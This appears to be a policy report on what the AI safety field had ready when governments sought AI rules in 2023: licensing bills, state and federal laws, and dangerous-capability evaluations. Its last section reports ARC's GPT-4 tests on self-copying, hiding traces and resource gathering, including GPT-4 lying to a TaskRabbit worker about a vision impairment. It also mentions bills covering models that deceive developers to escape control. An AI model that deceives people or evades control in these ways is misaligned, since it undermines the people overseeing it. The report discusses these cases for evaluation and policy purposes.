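# What the AI safety field was unprepared for when government attention arrived in 2023

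## What governments asked for in 2023 and how to judge readiness

The AI safety field is made up of researchers, policy analysts, nonprofits, funders and laboratory staff who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They worry about AI systems escaping human control, and about people using capable ones to make weapons or attack computer networks. Few politicians took much notice until late 2022. In 2023, senators, ministers and civil servants suddenly wanted bill text, tests for dangerous models, technical standards, advice on China and plans for international bodies. Critics have since argued that the field had little ready to offer. Others dispute that, and the field's readiness varied considerably from one request to the next.

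### The field before ChatGPT

At the end of 2022, about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning one that would kill humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, according to Benjamin Hilton's *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023). 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice. Hilton combined three separate counts and arrived at a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, which is a small field even at the upper end. About three quarters of the people were in technical research, leaving roughly a hundred for advocacy and for AI governance, the part of the field concerned with laws, institutions and company rules. The estimate is rough, since Hilton spent about two days on it and left out people whose work on other harms might help indirectly.

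The governance side mostly studied which goals to pursue and prepared more people to pursue them. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Luke Muehlhauser (2021) wrote that Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, spent its governance money on studies of how AI might develop, scholarships and professional networks, training for people who might later hold influential posts, and advocacy for the few goals its staff thought clearly worth having. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans, and he reported very little agreement on which of them would do more good than harm, or even on whether faster AI progress made catastrophe more likely.

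Some work was more practical. Muehlhauser singled out studies of the semiconductor supply chain, with policy options, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. But he mostly advised newcomers to build skills and credibility for a later "crunch time", which he thought would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

### A year of attention

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free public chatbot, on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large technological risks, published an open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* had polled the field before all this. It warned readers that events since ChatGPT had opened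 "various policy windows" and that the report might now have odd omissions.

The US government had AI policy documents of its own, but none were binding. In April the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, noted in its newsletter that developers could ignore the two main ones, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Commerce Department was inviting comments on how to regulate AI. The newsletter's round-up of proposals had five short entries, including a national regulator, clearer liability and enforcement through software built into chips. Muehlhauser also published a list of policy ideas that month.

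On 16 May a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the best record of what lawmakers wanted at the time. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. When Montgomery offered transparency and governance, Kennedy asked "Governance by whom?" and "Which rules?" He then told Marcus not to "just use concepts". Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, an agency able to recall products, and money for safety research. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, a set of safety tests, and independent audits. Kennedy asked Altman to send the details and to say whether anyone was qualified to run such a scheme, and Altman promised to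 provide names.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field.

In June the British government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead its new Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to spend on AI safety. On 21 June Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, presented a "SAFE Innovation" framework at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said Congress was in many ways "starting from scratch" and that even experts were not sure what policymakers should be asking (CSIS, 2023). He told the audience "We need your help" and promised a series of Insight Forums,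 closed sessions where senators would learn from invited experts.

By the second forum, on 24 October, members of Congress had rival proposals to choose from. TIME reported that month that one would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to obtain a licence and submit to independent audits, while a "light touch" bill would have let companies certify themselves. State legislators had introduced 191 AI bills by late September, and the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies.

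Governments took three large actions at the end of 2023. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order binds federal agencies without a vote in Congress. This one ran to 36 pages, covered everything from workers' rights to biological weapons, and required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. It also defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of its examples was a model that evades human control through deception, which had previously been a worry mainly within the AI safety field.

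President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. He then issued another order telling senior advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025).

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, jointly declared that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

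On 8 December 2023, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed on the AI Act, a binding law that sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few and regulates the dangerous ones. The European Commission had drafted it in 2021 around specific uses such as hiring and biometrics, and ChatGPT fitted none of them neatly. In April 2023, more than 50 experts, including the Center for AI Safety's director, urged legislators to cover general-purpose systems too, and the December text did so.

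### What officials wanted

These events yield seven concrete requests.

- A draft law. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme (a rule that a developer needs government permission before training or releasing certain models) and asked whether the witnesses had a particular kind of agency in mind. Marcus suggested the Food and Drug Administration as a model, and twice added that he was no expert on the matter.
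- Tests for dangerous abilities. Altman mentioned checking whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers, and offered Kennedy a long list of others. Biden's order set the bar at "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations".
- Technical standards, meaning agreed documents from a recognised body on how to build, measure or manage something. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that even ladders have them. The EU's legislators left much of the AI Act's detail to standards that nobody had yet written.
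- A way to examine a model's internals. Schumer wanted companies to explain, in terms any user could follow, why a system gave one answer and not another, and called this perhaps the greatest challenge in AI.
- Advice on national security and China. Graham said no international arrangement would work without dealing with China, then gave Altman one minute on how AI might change warfare. Altman replied that the subject was "very far out of my area of expertise".
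- A design for an international body. Senator Chris Coons raised the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a possible model and asked Marcus who should convene the talks. Marcus named several organisations and said he was not qualified to choose.
- A limit, or at least a measurable line, for the computing power that goes into training. The signatories of the pause letter wanted a halt above GPT-4's level, and both Biden's order and the AI Act came to include thresholds based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

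Nobody addressed these seven requests to the AI safety field. Kennedy was questioning two company executives and a professor, and the Future of Life Institute's part in that hearing was a memorandum in the printed record. Much of what the senators cared about was also outside the field's subject. They spent long stretches on election misinformation, songwriters' copyright and the survival of local newspapers, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said his biggest nightmare was perhaps the loss of jobs. It would be unfair to fault the field for having no plan for issues outside its subject. But each of the seven requests relates to something people in the field had said for years that governments would need.

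### How an idea reaches a lawmaker

A policy window is a limited period in which officials are willing to act on a problem and look for proposals. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term in the 1980s. He argued that a window opens when attention to a problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together, and that it may close before anyone has finished drafting.

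Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist who had covered Congress for many years, applied much the same idea to AI in a July 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. Policy stands still for long stretches, he argued, then moves all at once, and lawmakers use whatever ideas are available at that point. For them to pick up an idea, he said, it has to be "on the shelf" already, preferably after other people have criticized it in detail. It also has to come from a source that officials trust and already have a relationship with.

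The last condition matters more than outsiders expect. Klein described key policies that came about because the person in charge of a subcommittee happened to have known an analyst for years. A think-tank report with only seven readers can still succeed if five of them are the congressional staff who handle the issue. He recalled a cryptocurrency nonprofit in Washington with perhaps a dozen employees, which suddenly became important when Congress began to fight over crypto, because its staff were already there and people knew whom to call. His examples suggest that a hundred governance specialists could have been enough to have influence, but Klein thought they were in the wrong places.

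Klein also observed that friends of his who feared AI might kill everyone often did not know who Alondra Nelson was, though she had led the work on the White House's Blueprint. They had not read Schumer's speech, and when asked about Ted Lieu, a congressman active on AI, they answered, "Who's Ted Lieu?" Klein thought officials were relying on the heads of AI companies instead.

This is one columnist's account of his acquaintances, so it cannot show how common the ignorance was. The interview gives it some support, because when Klein asked the host, Rob Wiblin, whose proposals in Congress he found most interesting, Wiblin said he did not follow American policy closely enough to know. As his main counterexample, Klein praised CSET, which had money from funders close to the field, as the place Schumer chose for his big speech. Wiblin later inserted a correction, because the speech had been at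 CSIS. CSET still had a real presence in Washington, but the speech was not evidence that this presence had produced results. Wiblin also pointed out that Sunak was already meeting people in London who worried about extinction, so the distance Klein described may have been mostly American.

Commentators disagree about whether 2023 was a policy window. Klein thought Congress was only in an "educational phase" and would legislate after something had gone visibly wrong. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that ChatGPT's release opened a real window, but one too small for advocates' ambitions. He would have used it to build up bodies such as the AI safety institutes and left binding rules until the dangers were easier to see. He concedes that this is less persuasive if AI could become dangerous suddenly, with no smaller accidents first. The events of 2023 fit neither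 view perfectly. Congress passed no comprehensive law, as Klein expected, but Biden, Sunak and the EU's negotiators all acted within six weeks of one another and had to use the proposals that existed.

### Four levels of readiness

"Unprepared" can mean that nobody had thought of an idea, or that nobody had written it down in a form an official could use. To distinguish these, the following sections rate each proposal or tool on a four-level scale. The scale was created for this report, so nobody in 2023 was working to it. The table applies the scale to incident reporting, the idea that AI companies should tell the government when something goes badly wrong. The details are invented for illustration.

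| Level | What exists | Incident reporting at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Named | An idea with a label | "Companies should report serious AI incidents." |
| Specified | A choice of numbers, duties and institution | Developers above a stated size report to the Commerce Department within ten days. |
| Usable | Text or a procedure that an official can adopt | A bill section with definitions, penalties and confidentiality rules, plus the form a company fills in. |
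| Tested | Experience of trial, criticism and revision | Companies have filed reports, lawyers have found the loopholes, and drafters have closed them. |

Most of the difficulty lies between the upper two rows. People readily agree that companies should report incidents, but they disagree once someone has to define an incident. For example, regulators have to decide whether a model's failed attempt to copy itself during a laboratory test counts. If every such attempt counts, the agency will get more reports than it can handle, and if only deaths count, it will learn nothing until people have died. Medical device reporting is an example of the bottom row in practice. American manufacturers have had to report deaths and serious injuries since 1984, and in 1990 Congress extended the duty to hospitals.

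A proposal can reach a high level of readiness and still be flawed or fail. A usable bill can be bad policy, and a well-tested procedure can be rejected for lack of votes. The level also depends on who needs to use the proposal, since a test that a laboratory's own engineers run every week may be useless to an inspector without access to the model. Altman's answer to Kennedy falls between levels. He specified a type of institution and its duties, which is more than a label, but he proposed requiring a licence above "a certain scale of capabilities" without saying what an official should measure.

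## Drafting a law

To turn Altman's licensing proposal into a bill, a drafter would have had to decide who needs a licence, what the holder must do and which agency grants it. The bill would also need an event that triggers the duty, deadlines for the company and the agency, and a penalty for companies that ignore it. These choices depend on one another. If the trigger is a model's ability, the agency needs staff who can measure ability. It needs only an honest count of arithmetic operations if the trigger is training compute, but the rule may then miss a small model that is unusually dangerous. A fine of $1 million would do little to deter a company that spends $100 million on a single model.

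Outside groups do not have to write flawless legal prose, because lawyers in Congress's Office of Legislative Counsel polish the drafts that members' staff send them. But those lawyers do not choose the policy, so someone else has to decide it first.

### What existed in April 2023

In 2021 Muehlhauser had found little agreement on what governments should do. In April 2023, after many people had asked him for policy ideas, he published 12 for the United States. Three were about hardware. The government would track advanced chips and license large clusters of them, require security features on the chips, and ensure that clusters could be shut down quickly. Four dealt with the models themselves, through licences, export controls, protection against theft, and safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor. Two called for public money, one for safety research and the other for defensive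 computer security. The last three were incident reporting, clearer liability for harm, and an antitrust exemption so that competing companies could work together on safety.

As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of the 12 in enough detail to implement immediately, although experts had begun drafting details for most of them. He added that none had received enough scrutiny and that some might do more harm than good. He gave rough numbers for a few, suggesting for instance that export controls on models might start at the amount of compute that $1 billion could buy at the time. He gave no number for the licence for frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability of their time), and justified it in only two sentences. He argued that it would let officials see dangerous projects and limit their spread, and that without it they would struggle to enforce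 other rules, such as security requirements. This puts the licence at the "named" level of the four-level scale.

Earlier proposals were not much more developed. In 2020 the research centre GovAI suggested that AI companies commit in advance to sharing any enormous profits. Its researchers worked out possible brackets for the payments, which brought the idea partway to "specified", but they did not write a clause for a company to put in its charter. In 2021 the legal research group LawAI proposed a government waiver that would let AI developers agree on minimum safety standards without fear of antitrust prosecution. This proposal stayed at "named" because nobody drafted a letter for an official to sign.

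By July 2023 there were enough collections of policy ideas that people were compiling lists of them. Some collections described the policy tools available to a government without proposing how to use them. Others described the qualities a good policy should have but not how to achieve them. International agreements were a conspicuous gap. Some people in the field noticed that its ideas had become public faster than they had become concrete. A congressional aide could have learned from these lists what to worry about, but would still have had to make nearly all the choices that a bill requires.

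### Licensing, from a label to a bill

Licensing is a useful idea to follow from draft to draft because Altman, Muehlhauser and two senators all proposed it within five months of one another. The table shows the number of full months between ChatGPT's release and each document. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the unit of training compute.

| | April 2023 list | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | SB 294 | SB 1047 | Center for AI Policy bill |
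|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months after ChatGPT | 4 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 16 |
| Models covered | "Frontier AI models" | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models, and high-risk uses | "Frontier" models above an unstated amount of compute | Above 10^26 FLOP, or of similar ability | Four tiers, the second starting at 10^24 FLOP |
| Enforcer | Not stated | An independent body | An unnamed "reviewing body" | A new state office and the Attorney General | A new federal agency |
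| Penalty | Not stated | Lawsuits, no amounts | Liability, no amounts | Up to 30% of the cost of the model | Civil and criminal |
| Level | Named | Partly specified | Partly specified | Usable | Usable, except for the standard an applicant must meet |

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two senior members of the subcommittee that had questioned Altman, released the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* on 7 September 2023. The framework, preserved in the online archive AGORA, is five paragraphs long. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict rules on conflicts of interest.

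The senators gave a good deal more detail than Muehlhauser's entry. But GPT-4 was their only example of a sophisticated general-purpose model, so a company with a slightly weaker one could not have told whether it needed a licence. The senators also used "register" and "licensing" for what may have been the same step, and did not say whether a company would need permission before training a model or only before releasing it.

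About a week later, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294. His office explained in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) that this was an intent bill, which lawmakers use to invite comments before they write the full text. Developers would have had to disclose which risks they tested for and how they would respond to signs of danger. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. The duties would apply above a certain amount of training compute, but Wiener gave no figure, and the law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294* (2023) that the proposal didn't define "frontier" either.

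Wiener consulted the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, on the bill, and the center's founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed it. Wiener openly acknowledged that the bill was unfinished. He thought the best way to get feedback was to publish legislative text, and he promised a complete policy by January.

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, only a few weeks late, with the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm as one of three outside sponsors. The bill now included a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same as in Biden's executive order. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024), his office estimated that training a model that large would cost more than $100 million and expected it to be substantially more powerful than any model that then existed.

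In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee went through the March version of the bill clause by clause, including the steps a developer would have had to follow.

1. Before training, it decides whether it can reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", with a margin for safety. If it can, it certifies this to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.
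2. If it cannot, it may still train the model, but only with protection against theft, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol. It may not start at all while there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
3. After training, it tests the model. If the results still do not support a certificate, it adds safeguards before release, and it holds the model back if the risk remains unreasonable.
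4. From then on it reviews its safeguards periodically and reports safety incidents within 72 hours.

A model had a hazardous capability if it would make certain harms much easier to cause. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model doing things that would be crimes if a person did them. The fine could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and 30% for a repeat violation. A court could also order a full shutdown, but only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.

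Operators of computing clusters also had duties if the cluster's theoretical speed was at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, so the two thresholds were reasonably consistent. Operators had to find out who their customers were and what they wanted the computing power for, and keep records of this for seven years.

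The developer judged its own model and the state reviewed the paperwork. This was not a licence in the strict sense, because no official had to approve anything before training began. Even so, the drafters had answered every question that the senators in Washington had left open. They then had to correct the kind of mistakes that occur in legal text but not in a list of ideas. The committee's analysts noted that the words "in 2024" had been left in the definition of a covered model by mistake, and Wiener agreed to remove them.

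The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, drafted a licensing law and published it on 9 April 2024 as *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Model legislation is a complete draft bill that an outside group writes for lawmakers to adopt or adapt. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the bill section by section in *RTFB*.

The bill sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. A developer whose system used at least 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of SB 1047's figure, would have to register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any of the specified benchmarks, it would count as "high-concern" and training would have to stop. A high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) and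 the release. Each permit would cover one system, and a substantial change would require a new application. Makers of weather forecasting tools, fraud detectors and similar tools could use a form of less than two pages.

Officials would score each application to train a model, giving credit for a fixed compute budget, a prediction of what the model would be able to do, and a plan for halting if the prediction proved wrong. The draft set no passing score and no amount for the application fee. Mowshowitz thought the criteria were a great start but wanted more of them to be firm requirements. Under the draft, a company could assemble a very expensive project without knowing whether it would get permission, and officials could consider an applicant's reputation, which might shut out newcomers or people the government disliked. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called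 the whole scheme unconstitutional.

American statutes often leave such details to an agency, and there is a good argument for doing so when the technology changes every few months. But as a result, 16 months after ChatGPT's release, the most detailed licensing proposal anyone had published still left open the hardest question, which is how safe a system must be to get a license.

### Finding an agency

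People who saw the draft also kept asking which Cabinet department would run the new office, so Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, and his colleagues had to study how the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. NIST, which is part of Commerce and had written the government's AI risk framework, seemed a natural place for the office. But its employees explained that NIST was not a regulator and had no interest in hosting enforcement, which the center's staff had not learned from their reading.

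Green-Lowe says a literature review would never have turned this up, because academic papers seldom mention what NIST wants. He is partly right. NIST's lack of regulatory power was public knowledge, and anyone who had worked at Commerce could easily have explained it, but researchers who only needed to write "a federal agency" had no reason to ask. The center concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office. Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same thing in December 2024, and all three major federal bills of late 2026 also named Commerce.

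### Whether text was what was lacking

The field lacked more than a finished bill in 2023. California's legislature later passed one, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules for frontier models up to June 2026, includes the relevant part of his veto message. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous.

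SB 1047's requirements were probably a bigger obstacle than its wording. A better definition could have met Newsom's complaint about the drafting, but that complaint is hard to take entirely at face value. A year later he signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, which does even less about small models because it starts at the same 10^26 FLOP and reserves its fullest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But SB 53 was much lighter on the companies it covered, and the industry had fought SB 1047 hard. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

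The Center for AI Policy had a different problem: it had a bill but nobody to introduce it. The center's release lists no congressional sponsor and ends with an invitation to work together. Typically, a member of Congress wants to act and then asks staff for a draft. Green-Lowe later argued that the field had too many researchers and too few advocates, and his own bill is a fair example of how little a draft can do without advocates.

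Still, text did influence legislation when it was available at the right time. According to CSIS, the compute threshold in Biden's October 2023 order, since revoked, is still the reference point for most state bills, and the people negotiating the AI Act also used it as a benchmark. Drafters who needed a figure took the one that another government had already defended in public. If anyone had published a definition of "safe enough", it might have spread in the same way.

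No one can know whether a complete licensing bill in May 2023 would have changed anything in Washington. Senators had just spent a hearing asking for details, so some would probably have read it. But by October they had several proposals to choose from and passed none. The lack of a draft may have reduced the field's influence somewhat in 2023, but it does not explain the defeats of 2024.

### What the states enacted

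Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators had moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Since the veto, three states have passed laws on frontier models: California's SB 53 in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026.

All three center on a published safety framework. A large developer must write down which severe harms its models might cause, how it tests for them, what it will do to prevent them and how it protects the models from theft. It must then publish the document, with trade secrets removed if necessary. This is close to what Wiener had sketched in SB 294. All three also kept incident reporting, which was on Muehlhauser's list. California and Illinois normally allow 15 days for a report, and New York allows 72 hours, but all three require one within 24 hours when people are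 in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

State laws also began to cover the field's main worry, loss of control over a model. According to CSIS, the drafters of SB 53 were the first in the United States to list it as a risk in its own right, and the final versions of the New York and Illinois laws include it too. However, the threshold for a catastrophe is high, at roughly 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

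Other ideas did not become law. None of the three states requires a licence. The shutdown requirement was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and legislators left it out of every later state bill that CSIS examined. The enacted laws also no longer include duties for companies that rent out computing power. The New York bill originally included mandatory outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a clause covering cheap models distilled from (trained to imitate) larger ones, but none of these remained when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it.

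Requirements for independent checks have had the most uneven history. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to require companies to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed the requirement before the final vote, so companies there only have to disclose whether they used one. A similar proposal in New York met fierce opposition. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory, though auditors may not have adequate tests.

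CSIS concluded that the most burdensome proposals had failed, while the ones that became law mirrored what the industry was already doing. This is probably both because companies lobbied away whatever would have burdened them and because legislators preferred duties that someone had already tried out. A safety framework that several laboratories have published is much easier to require than a permit that nobody has ever issued. The industry was also supplying legislators with text, which the field had been slow to do. Anthropic, for example, published a proposed transparency framework in 2025 and recommended it to legislators.

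These laws are now starting to be tested in practice. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues expect California's choices in implementing its law to affect the rest of the country and other governments (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

### Congress in 2026

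Federal drafting sped up once the states had produced something to work from. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Much of its length came from other legislators' bills. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), listed provisions on fraud, whistleblowers, education and data centres' energy use. It also listed one that would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models and does not yet have its own statute.

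The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This provision divided people who otherwise liked the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but a net loss as written because of its effect on the states.

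On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its central part as the FRONTIER Act, according to a release from Obernolte's office (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, compares the two versions. The draft had covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained the most powerful model in the world without having any duties under it. In the July bill, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish information about it and report incidents. Heavier duties, including annual independent audits, depend on a company's revenue and its spending on AI. The deadline for incident reports fell from 15 days to 72 hours.

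The July bill also improved the definition of an incident. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, had noted that the June draft, unlike the state laws, left out models that deceive their developers to escape control. The July bill includes them, except when the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody gets hurt. The Canary post interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, but recommends tightening the wording so that no company could argue otherwise. Legislators in 2023 had barely started to consider such questions.

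The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. The fine would be up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation, so a company that defied such an order for the full 45 days could owe $450 million. But the drafters gave the new office no money and no power to demand documents. They also dropped the whistleblower protections, which the post's author found odd because the June draft had handled them well.

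Wiener had started with almost nothing and taken five months to turn an intent bill into full text. Obernolte and Trahan could borrow definitions from three states, and recent news supported their case. That same July, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, they cited an incident in which OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own.

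Well-drafted bills did not lead to votes. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Three years after their framework, Blumenthal and Hawley were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator Kennedy, who in 2023 had asked each witness for two or three plain rules, was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill, one of three AI bills in Congress with no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

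By December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original with Trahan, is not formally on the new version.
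- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing law. A company would need approval before it could release an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended things their models do to other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models grow more capable, and require people to oversee the work.

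Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and its timetable its biggest flaw. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Its sponsors are still asking for comments. They published an outline on 19 November, and Representative Don Beyer said in a release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that they wanted constructive feedback on the direction of their work. Wiener had also used SB 294 to seek feedback, though it contained far less text.

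Outsiders also now write in more detail. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball specifies who counts as the developer of a model after someone else has modified it, and distinguishes four ways of distributing a model. A congressional office could copy such definitions directly into a bill, which nobody could have done with the lists of 2023.

Several ideas that state legislators had dropped came back at the federal level, including shutdown orders, liability and licensing. Licensing has even arrived in practice, without a statute. In June 2026 the Trump administration set up an officially voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. A month later, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that there were doubts about whether it was truly voluntary, and outsiders could not be sure how the review worked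 or what counted as a frontier model. By October, Conner (2026) was calling it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had still not published the framework, and it was unclear which models needed a review.

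## Testing a model for dangerous abilities

Licences, shutdown orders and pre-release reviews all depend on someone finding out what a model can do. The usual tool is an evaluation, or "eval", a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Altman had mentioned one to the Senate that tests whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers. Running that test would have taken an official seven steps.

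1. Choose a harm. Here it is a model that keeps running where nobody can switch it off.
2. Define an ability that would enable the harm. "Copying itself" is too loose, so the official might settle on renting a server, installing a working copy there and paying the bill, all without human help.
3. Build tasks that call for this ability, in a setting where success does no damage.
4. Elicit the full ability. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to show everything it can do, for example by giving it better tools, rewording the instructions or training it on similar tasks.
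5. Score the attempts and estimate how far off the score might be.
6. Compare the result with a human baseline, such as what the same people manage without the model.
7. Decide, ideally beforehand, which result triggers which action.

Researchers can do much of the first three steps at their desks. The fourth requires the developer's cooperation, because outsiders usually can't retrain a model they can only access over the internet. The last is partly a political choice, since it depends on how much risk the public should bear.

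### The test of GPT-4

In early 2023 the field could point to one serious attempt to test a model for dangerous abilities. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's nonprofit, and described the results in the safety section of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ARC's testers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this system, given a cloud server and a little money, could make more money, copy itself and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included tricking a particular person with a fake message, setting up a language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on the current one.

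In one task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The exchange is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had cherry-picked the examples in its report.

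ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources. But ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the version released to the public. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, two areas where weaknesses had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI said ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final model before anyone could make a "reliable judgement", so by the company's own account, the main test for loss of control was unfinished when GPT-4 came out.

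ARC's testing team, by then called ARC Evals, published a fuller account later that year in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), and called the work a pilot study. The released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version. OpenAI had trained it in the meantime to be more helpful and less harmful, without trying to make it better at copying itself. In a post announcing the work, *ARC Evals new report*, the team added that results depended heavily on the quality of the prompts and of the software around the model. They still thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get either GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude close to the danger level without fine-tuning.

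For other dangers, OpenAI relied mostly on expert opinion. It recruited more than 50 outside specialists to probe the model for flaws, a practice known as red teaming. The weapons team put a set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research. Computer security experts found that it could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. OpenAI considered this work useful but not comprehensive, and noted that the weapons team had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the model.

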